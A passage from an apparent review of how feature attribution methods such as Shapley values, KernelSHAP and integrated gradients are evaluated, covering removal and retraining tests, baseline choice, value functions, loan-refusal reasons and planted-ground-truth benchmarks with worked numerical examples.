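| First two scores swapped | 0.0114 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Last four scores reversed | 0.0003 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In this model, infidelity equals the MSE to the Shapley values, and faithfulness correlation equals the Pearson correlation with them, for sets of any size. The correlation depends on the sizes of the scores but is unaffected by errors in their mean or overall scale.

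Deletion uses only the attribution's order, but the model's outputs determine how much each ordering mistake raises the score. A feature in place R stays in the input for R − 1 steps and adds R − 1 times its effect to the total. Swapping the first two features therefore raises the deletion score by 0.20, and reversing the last four raises it by 0.10. The swap was 40 times worse than the reversal by MSE, while the reversal was ten times worse than the swap by Spearman correlation. Deletion falls between them, and the unimportant features don't dominate its score even though it uses only their order.

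### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model for which three tests each give a different attribution the best score. The model outputs 20 with all features present, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Scores | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency, top two (low is better) | Comprehensiveness, top two (high is better) |
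|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Interactions between the features cause the disagreement. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 12, but the first two features on their own produce an output of only 1.

People can read an attribution as predicting changes in the output, as ranking the features, or as selecting an important set, and each test checks one of these readings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the evaluator should choose the test that matches how people will use the attribution, and they don't conclude that two of the tests must be wrong.

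Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. It compares the applicant with an approved profile, computes Shapley values for groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest values as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a perturbation test. The test replaces random sets of the applicant's features with the approved profile's values, using KernelSHAP's weights, and records how far the predicted risk falls. The reported reasons are the groups whose share of replaced features correlates best with that fall. To defend the procedure, the bank would have to explain why these replacements and weights are the right ones for a refusal notice.

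### Removing tokens from reviews

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether attributions closer to their reference also described the model better by removing the highest-scored tokens from Yelp and ToxiGen texts and measuring the model's accuracy. They compared the reference, the amortised attributions, and versions in which 30%, 60% or all of the texts received a mixture of an amortised attribution and one computed from twelve sampled orders.

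The attributions did better as more texts received the mixture. When 60% of the Yelp reviews received it, the accuracy curve was close to the reference's over the highest-scoring 30% of tokens. Closeness to the reference and performance on the model therefore improved together.

This result modestly supports using a reference. KernelSHAP computes the reference by removing tokens and recording the output, so we should expect it to agree somewhat with a removal test. The result also can't show whether MSE or Spearman correlation is the better guide, because the mixtures improved both on Yelp. In Yang's masking test on MNLI, where the two measures disagreed, the results agreed better with Spearman correlation.

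### Features that can replace each other

Removal tests can miss features that duplicate each other. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so whichever feature the evaluator removes first appears useless. If infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, the attribution (0, 0), which implies that neither feature matters, gets a perfect score of 0, while the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5), get 0.25.

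An evaluator can also remove features together. If the two single features and the pair are equally likely to be removed, the infidelity of (0, 0) rises to 0.33 and that of (0.5, 0.5) falls to 0.17. The best possible attribution is (0.33, 0.33), with 0.11. No attribution reaches zero infidelity, because one score per feature cannot represent the fact that either feature is enough. Reporting sufficiency and comprehensiveness together also helps. Here, each feature alone has the best possible sufficiency, 0, and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. This combination indicates that the features are interchangeable.

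However, testing larger sets does not make the tests agree. Suppose the model also has a third feature that raises the output by 0.4, as in the earlier comparison of Shapley values with single removals.

| Order of the features | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Third, first, second | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| First, third, second | 2.4 | 3.8 |

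Ranking the features by their Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 gives the best deletion score, because the output falls by 1 only when both interchangeable features are gone. The best insertion score comes from adding one interchangeable feature, then the third feature, and last the other interchangeable one, which adds nothing once the first is present. Deleting features in that order gives the worst deletion score.

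### Unnatural inputs

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may become less confident about one with a grey square in it because the picture is strange, even if the square hides nothing important. An evaluator can also search directly for the order of removal that changes the output most, but that order need not reflect how the model normally makes decisions (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*).

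*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion suffers less from this problem than insertion does, because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black square. Insertion also favours scores spread over a wide area, because they restore more secondary information. This may be why the RISE attribution method does especially well on insertion, while the sharper method proposed in that paper does best on deletion.

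In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how unnatural each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from unnatural images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

One remedy evaluators have tried is to make only very small changes to the input. This keeps the input natural, but it tests how the output responds near that input, which the gradient describes, rather than what happens when a feature is absent. Another is to replace the removed feature with plausible content from a generative model. Picard and colleagues show how this can fail with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the space with more snow, so the evidence is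 still there.

The objection applies to a Shapley reference as well as to a perturbation test. KernelSHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, so its scores depend on the same kind of unnatural input.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline, the value that replaces a deleted feature, can determine which attribution method scores best. Picard and colleagues show this for a linear model, where the best deletion order can be worked out exactly. Suppose the two coefficients are 0.1 and 0.5 and the feature values are 10 and 1. The features then contribute 1 and 0.5 to the output. If the baseline is zero, removing the first feature lowers the output more, so the best deletion order follows the coefficient times the value. Gradient × input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all give this order. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline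 to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

Now suppose the test perturbs a feature by subtracting random noise between 0 and 1. On average this lowers the output by 0.05 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The best order now depends only on the coefficients, and both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, give that order. Picard and colleagues state this result for added noise, but adding noise raises the output, so the gradient's order gives the highest deletion score instead of the lowest. The sign needs correcting, but their main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the coefficients whether the noise is added or subtracted.

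Picard and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They computed 14,000 attributions for a ResNet50, a convolutional network, and scored them with 11 baselines, including zeros, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequencies. They used 6,000 attributions and nine baselines for a vision transformer. On both models, the deletion rankings of the methods varied greatly with the baseline. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but they attribute this to the unnatural starting image. Insertion scores may mostly reflect how quickly a method gets the model back to familiar inputs.

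Other researchers had proposed reducing this dependence by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The combined score was also unstable when Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines. They suggest that earlier results were more encouraging because those tests used only baselines that remove little information. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also produced more unnatural images. The model also confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of the baseline for most standard baselines, which means those baselines were not neutral.

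They propose making a baseline for each model by optimising an image until the input to the model's last layer is close to zero, so that this layer receives almost no information about any class. This removed more information than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training data. It is a better compromise, but this does not establish that the rankings it produces are correct.

A defender of perturbation tests can reply that changing the baseline changes what the test measures. Many attribution methods measure a feature's effect relative to a particular baseline, and Cai and colleagues argue that testing them with a different one introduces bias. On this view, an attribution computed against a black image should be tested by painting pixels black. The rankings could then differ between baselines without any of them being wrong, just as the model that multiplies two inputs has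 different Shapley values for different baselines. The reply works for testing one method against its own definition, but it is less useful for comparing methods that use different baselines or for testing the plain gradient, which has no baseline.

### Retraining the model

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a model on unnatural inputs. The evaluator computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the highest-scored features from every input, and trains a new model on the altered inputs, so that they are normal for that model. If its accuracy is much lower than the original model's, the attributions must have found the informative features. They found that many popular methods did no better on this test than removing features at random.

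ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose the original model uses only one of two equally informative features. A model retrained without that feature can learn to use the other and reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues point out that ROAR would then penalise the attribution, even though the attribution correctly identified the feature the original model used.

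The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of the pixels from images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one version they removed a central circle. In the other they also removed a small region near the edge whose position depended on the class. The original model's accuracy was 24% on the first version and 29% on the second. After retraining, accuracy was 60% on the first (66% in the figure's caption) and 88% on the second, where the new model had learned to identify the class from the position of the small region.

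Cai and colleagues identify another cause of ROAR's surprising results, which they call the sign issue. Removing the features with the highest scores first leaves those with negative scores, which can be very informative. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and a feature raises the raw score of the correct class from 1 to 2 and that of the other class from 0 to 2. The probability of the correct class falls from 73% to 50%, so the feature gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence for both classes. Once the stronger evidence has been removed, a retrained model can use such features to recognise the correct class.

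They propose several changes:

- Ranking features by absolute score, so that strongly negative features are removed too.
- Keeping the highest-scored features instead of removing them, so that higher accuracy after retraining is better.
- Fine-tuning the original model instead of training a new one from scratch.
- Fine-tuning only the last layer, which with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

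Their first experiments used three small image datasets. With 90% of the features removed, every attribution method again did worse than random under ROAR, and integrated gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the highest-scored features instead, integrated gradients came first on all three.

They also measured the gap between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the highest-scored features and the other from removing features by absolute score. They fine-tuned only the last layer for both curves. A larger gap means the attribution separates important from unimportant features more clearly.

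| Dataset and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients usually does best on the new tests, and Cai and colleagues count this in the tests' favour because the method's theory led them to expect it. That reasoning is partly circular, since a test chosen for agreeing with a theory is weak evidence for that theory. The tests also remove features by setting them to the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour the method for the reasons Picard and colleagues give.

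The Swin transformer result is therefore more informative, because it went against expectation. Integrated gradients scored barely better than random on that model, although a version that also averages over added noise scored about 30 on both ImageNet models. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may have cancelled along the straight line from the baseline. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The two features are equal all along the line, so integrated gradients gives both a score of zero, yet removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. They propose averaging over several paths, but that would not always help. In this example, the Shapley values are also zero, even though they average over both orders of adding the features.

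Fine-tuning only the last layer keeps the test much closer to the original model, since the layers that extract features from the image stay the same. The objection to retraining still partly applies, because the new last layer can weight those features differently from the old one and might learn something from the shape of the region that remains.

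## Whether a Shapley reference is the right target

An attribution with an MSE of 0 and a Spearman correlation of 1 matches its reference exactly, including any faults in the reference. One such fault is sampling noise, which more model calls can reduce. Even when the Shapley values are exact, there are more serious doubts about the choice of value function and about what people can infer about a model from those values.

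### Replacing absent features

A value function that does not use a fixed baseline can draw replacement values from the data in two ways. Marginal sampling ignores the features that are present. Conditional sampling draws only values that fit those features, so a person with large savings would tend to get a high replacement income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on the *shapr* package that Lundberg and Lee's estimation method computes the marginal one. Most other packages do the same.

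Suppose a model takes an applicant's income and savings as inputs and outputs the income unchanged. Both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8, and are measured in standard deviations from the average. The applicant's income is 1 and savings are 2. Someone who knew only the savings would expect an income of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
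|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Shapley value of savings** | 0 | 0.8 |

Both attributions are exact. If one served as the reference for the other, the MSE would be 0.64 and the Spearman correlation −1. A fixed baseline at the average gives the same scores as marginal sampling here, but not for every model. If the model multiplied income by savings, income and savings would each score 1 with the fixed baseline and 0.6 with marginal sampling, but −0.6 and 1.8, respectively, with conditional sampling.

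The example favours marginal sampling, because a lender who told this applicant that savings had affected the output would be wrong. Jullum and colleagues still prefer conditional sampling. They argue that marginal sampling creates unnatural inputs, and that the model's output on them has little practical relevance.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show how much such inputs can distort Shapley values. They construct a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, although the feature's marginal Shapley value is zero for every input in the data. Their data lie on a ring, but a model with only nine possible inputs can have the same property. The table gives the outputs of one such model. Only the four inputs in bold occur in the data, each equally often.

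| | First feature = 0 | First feature = 1 | First feature = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature = 2 | −3 | **0** | 3 |
| Second feature = 1 | **1** | 0 | **−1** |
| Second feature = 0 | −3 | **0** | 3 |

In the middle row, moving the first feature from 0 to 2 changes the output from 1 to −1. Yet for the input on the left of that row, the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second feature gets the full score of 1. If the first feature joins first, the expected output falls from 0 to −1, because half of the replacement values for the second feature give an output of −3. If it joins second, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The first feature also scores 0 for the other three inputs in the data. Conditional sampling never uses the corners, and it gives the first feature 1 and the second 0 for the left input in the middle row.

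This matters because scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column independently before computing the scores, so that the average also covers combinations of values missing from the original data. In the nine-input example, this raises the first feature's average from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a low average on shuffled data does justify discarding a feature. Their proof for KernelSHAP holds even if its estimates are far from the exact Shapley values, so the user gets this guarantee without a close match to a reference.

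When features are correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once in that situation.

### Scoring value functions with MSE_v

Conditional value functions are hard to compute because the conditional distributions are usually unknown. The shapr package offers about ten ways to estimate them, and a measure called MSE_v for comparing the results:

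MSE_v = average over sets S and inputs x of [f(x) − v̂(S, x)]²

where f(x) is the model's output with every feature present and v̂(S, x) is the estimated value for the features in S. The measure requires no true attributions. By squared error, the conditional expectation is the best possible prediction of the output from the features in S. The expected MSE_v of an estimate is therefore its average squared distance from the true conditional values plus a constant that is the same for every method.

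One of the two limits Jullum and colleagues describe is that the constant is unknown, so MSE_v can be used to rank methods but not to tell how close any of them is to the optimum. In the income example, the true conditional values have an MSE_v of 0.18 over the two sets with one feature, because savings do not predict income perfectly. An evaluator who didn't know the true values could not tell that 0.18 was the best possible score.

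The second limit is that MSE_v measures errors in the value function, which can cancel in the Shapley values. If an estimate were 0.3 too high for both single-feature sets in the example, the MSE_v would rise by 0.09, but both Shapley values would still be exact. Jullum and colleagues still consider MSE_v a decent measure. In a large simulation study by Olsen and colleagues, methods with lower MSE_v also tended to have lower mean absolute error in their Shapley values.

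We also cannot use MSE_v to choose between marginal and conditional sampling, because it treats the conditional values as correct. In the income example, marginal sampling has an MSE_v of 0.5, much worse than 0.18, even though it correctly gives savings a score of zero.

The same choice affects references from TreeSHAP, which many benchmarks treat as exact. One version of the algorithm is meant to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues warn that this version is often severely biased. An evaluator therefore needs to know which version produced a reference and what that version was supposed to compute.

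### Reasons for refusing a loan

Even when everyone agrees on the value function, Shapley values may not be what people want to know. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a loan refusal with four adverse factors. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past missed payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The table compares the Shapley values with the effect of replacing one factor at a time with an approved applicant's value.

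| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of replacing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The MSE between the two attributions is 2, their Spearman correlation is −0.78, and they have no top-two factor in common. A notice with two reasons based on Shapley values would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would lower the applicant's risk more. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5, correcting credit use alone would have been enough for approval, but correcting missed payments alone would not.

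American rules settle only part of this. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose factors they actually scored and to include every principal reason. A 2026 revision of the regulation kept the notice requirement. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and they may choose their own method of selecting reasons. One of the two example methods picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

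Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and their purposes favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers who proposed using Shapley values allowed for this comparison, but illustrated their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The rules do not say how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. In this example, the aim of helping applicants favours the effects of single replacements.

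Single replacements can also fail because, like removal tests, they can miss interchangeable features. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* the credit history or the credit use was adverse, both would score 0, and a notice based on these scores would omit the largest penalty. The Shapley values would again be 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, although the applicant would now need to fix both factors to remove the penalty, rather than just one. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the Shapley values could not reveal this difference.

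### Inferring how a model behaves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about this loss of information in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has the efficiency property, meaning here that its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

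The theorem also assumes that the baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Under these assumptions, a feature can have any score, whatever the model does near the input.

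We can see why from a model with one feature, where the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and straight lines join the outputs in the table. Completeness alone then determines the feature's score, which is the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
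| C | −5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |

Near the input, raising the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but the feature's score is 0 in both. Models A and C behave identically near the input, but the feature's score differs between them. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature model.

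Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models where the output would rise, plus the lowest among all models where it would fall, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst-case guarantee, but Bilodeau and colleagues also offer evidence that such failures are not confined to the worst case. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range.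 SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

A stronger reply is that these questions are about small changes, while a Shapley value compares the input with a distribution of other inputs. In the table, 0 correctly gives how far the outputs of models A and B moved between the baseline and the input. The error is to read it as describing what happens near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real example of such an inference, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

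They recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that test it directly. For example, a user might want to know whether a watermark of ten pixels affects an image classifier. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 model calls are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

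The theorem does not apply to simple classes of models, such as linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how simple a class must be in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some outputs the model could otherwise have given on other inputs. Exact marginal Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not of unlimited depth. The scores for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can isolate any other points in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the scores.

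The result is less damaging to Shapley values than it sounds, because it also holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, where the Shapley values give every feature's contribution exactly. Shapley values are uninformative for these models only because a correct account of one prediction gives no information about the others. The positive result is also weak, since ruling out a single unusual pattern of outputs would be enough to count as informative.

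### Features that guarantee the prediction

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a different objection, based on a logical definition of relevance and first set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva show that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature zero and an irrelevant one a larger score.

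*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A regression tree has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, and the second has no influence as long as the first stays at 1.

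| Features present | Expected output | 1 if the output is guaranteed, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the first feature** | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the second feature** | 0.25 | 0 |

With the usual value function, the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its score averages to zero. Conditional sampling would give the same score because the features are independent.

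*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objections that small artificial models prove little about real ones and that other definitions of the Shapley value might avoid the problem. It replies to the second that it uses the well-established definition from Lundberg and Lee. Later examples partly answer the first. In one, a continuous model with two real-valued features, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one 0.5. These examples prove that the problem can occur in many kinds of model, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice.

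One can also reject the logical standard. Someone who learned only that the second feature was 1 would be right to raise their expectation of the output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the feature's score of 0.25 reflects that. Relevance is a yes-or-no property based on what guarantees the output, whereas a Shapley value averages changes in the expected output. A conflict between them is a serious fault only if people take a score of zero to mean that a feature did not matter. Many do, which is why Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading.

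The critics keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the flaws to the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) holds that it is their only source. The new value function, shown in the last column of the table, is 1 if the features in the set guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For regression, a tolerance determines which outputs count as the same prediction. With this value function, the Shapley formula gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero and every relevant feature a positive score.

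In the loan example, this correction can favour the factors that the ordinary Shapley values put last. Suppose each factor can take only the applicant's value or the approved applicant's value, the penalty of 4 applies only when credit history and credit use are both adverse, and the applicant missed approval by 3.5. Refusal is guaranteed only if credit history, credit use and at least one other factor keep their adverse values. The corrected scores are 0.42 each for credit history and credit use and 0.08 each for the other two. But if the applicant missed approval by only 2, changing any one factor to the approved applicant's value would be enough for approval, and all four would score 0.25. The corrected scores reflect the decision but not the size of each effect, so they would be a poor reference for someone who wants to know how much each factor raised the risk.

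They are also at least as hard to compute as the usual scores. For complex models, the nuSHAP software tests whether a set of features is sufficient only on a sample of inputs. If the sample is the training data and a feature in the set has a rare value, no other input may share that value, so the set would count as sufficient by default.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using rank-biased overlap on the top five features. They report essentially no correlation, but this overstates their results. The average overlap was 0.84 on Iris and about 0.7 on another dataset, but below 0.55 on the other nine, including 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The low overlaps show that the choice of value function often changes which features rank highest. The comparison can't establish that SHAP's rankings are wrong, because nuSHAP meets the logical standard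 by design.

### What a reference can still measure

A Shapley reference remains valid for measuring approximation error, even if all of these objections are correct. The corrected scores need references too, because nuSHAP estimates them by sampling random orders of the features. Anyone who built a faster estimator of the corrected scores would have to compare its output with exact or converged values.

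A Shapley reference causes difficulty when a user wants something other than Shapley values. If an estimator of the Shapley values is unbiased, its expected MSE to any other target is its expected MSE to the Shapley values plus the MSE between the Shapley values and that target. In the original loan example, the MSE between the Shapley values and the effects of single replacements is 2. An unbiased estimator with an expected MSE of 0.1 to the Shapley values therefore has an expected MSE of 2.1 to those effects, and reducing the 0.1 tenfold only lowers the 2.1 to 2.01.

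Scores that are closer to the Shapley values can be worse at ranking the effects of single replacements. The exact Shapley values have a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with these effects, while random scores average 0. An applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most would do better with the replacement effects, which take only five model calls to compute for four factors.

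## Tests on models whose use of features is known

Researchers do not need to compute a reference when they explain a model whose use of its features they already know. They can compare attributions with this known answer, called a planted ground truth, by MSE, by rank correlation, or by the share of the attribution that falls on the right features. Some use a model so simple that they can see how it uses its features. Others alter a dataset so that an accurate model has to use a chosen feature, or generate data from a function they wrote themselves.

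We can know how the data were generated without knowing how the model works. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels from those that influence the model's predictions. An attribution should describe the model, so it should credit a misleading feature if the model relies on it.

### Reading the scores from a simple model

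Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, who argued for Spearman correlation on absolute scores, took their correct scores from two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. The probabilities these models output are not sums of separate feature effects, but the log-odds are. For logistic regression,

log-odds = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ

so they took wᵢxᵢ, the coefficient times the value, as the true score of feature i. For naive Bayes, the true score is the logarithm of how much more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

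The tests used explanations of the log-odds on 20 tabular datasets, with 5,000 samples each for LIME and KernelSHAP. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the attributions and the true scores.

| Model explained | LIME | KernelSHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Some averages for single datasets were negative, such as −0.30 for KernelSHAP on an insurance dataset. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 40 datasets and added linear regression. LIME and SHAP passed the tests on linear regression but often failed them on the two classifiers.

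These failures look serious, but the "true" scores depend on a definition. Multiplying the coefficient by the value compares the input with zero. Shapley values with marginal sampling compare it with the average input, so for a linear model they equal wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the feature's average. Other benchmarks have used the coefficient alone, which Rahnama and colleagues criticise because it gives every input the same scores. The three definitions can disagree completely, as in this linear model:

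| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Average | Coefficient alone | Coefficient × value | Coefficient × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | **8** | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | **4** |

A different feature ranks first under each definition, and the scores under the first and third have a Spearman correlation of −1. The plain gradient gives exactly the first set of scores, gradient × input the second, and Shapley values with marginal sampling the third. The choice of definition therefore determines which method looks perfect.

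The 2021 study defends coefficient times value as the only decomposition the model uses to produce its log-odds. But subtracting each feature's average from its value and adding Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ to the intercept gives the same log-odds. The two definitions agree when the features are standardised, because their averages are then zero. However, the study standardised numerical features but not categorical ones, and standardising does not make the definitions agree for naive Bayes.

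The definition cannot explain all of the results, however. When a model's log-odds are a sum of separate feature effects, permutation importance and exact marginal Shapley values have the same absolute size, because both measure how far a feature's effect is from its average effect, so the two methods should tie if they use the same background data. Permutation importance did better, which surprised the researchers, and they had no good explanation. A method that uses only inputs and outputs also treats the log-odds of a logistic regression like any other linear function, so if it passes on linear regression and fails on logistic regression, the cause must be a difference in the datasets or the set-up. The low averages are therefore weak evidence that LIME or SHAP cannot explain linear models.

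Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, applied the same idea to thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. They derived the true scores from each model's additive structure. Their results suggest that every method eventually fails, especially when the model uses interactions between features.

### Changing the data so that a feature must matter

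Zhou and colleagues test attributions of ordinary neural networks, whose true scores can't be read directly from the model. They first weaken the link between the original features and the labels, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. In a two-class problem, a model that uses only the original features has an expected accuracy no higher than r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They then add a new feature that does predict the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. If r is 0.5 and a model reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the watermark.

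Relabelling fixes a flaw in earlier tests. One used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds perfectly matched the class, and its designers assumed that a correct attribution would highlight only the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone, so a correct attribution could also highlight the animal.

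They also count the place where a watermark would have been on an image without one, because a model can use the watermark's absence as evidence. Their image test used photographs of easily confused bird species and five types of change: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that reached at least 95% accuracy. Almost all of the absolute attribution should have fallen in the changed region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores.

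Small errors spread over many pixels can lower this measure substantially. Suppose the region covers 10% of the image and every pixel in it scores 1, while every other pixel scores 0.1. Only 53% of the attribution falls in the region, even though all of its pixels rank above the rest.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles could predict the label. Many people read attention weights as attributions. The models were over 97% accurate, but over 11 training runs an average of only 10.3% of their attention weight was on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

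They also tested rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those words alone. These models almost always selected the articles. When only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, the models still selected mostly articles, but a version trained by reinforcement learning often selected articles from the other half.

A further test raised r above 0.5, so that the original features kept some of their value. For a perfect model, the new feature's Shapley share of the accuracy is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. Most attributions did not follow this pattern. This is weaker evidence of failure, because a feature's share of a model's accuracy need not equal its share of a single prediction.

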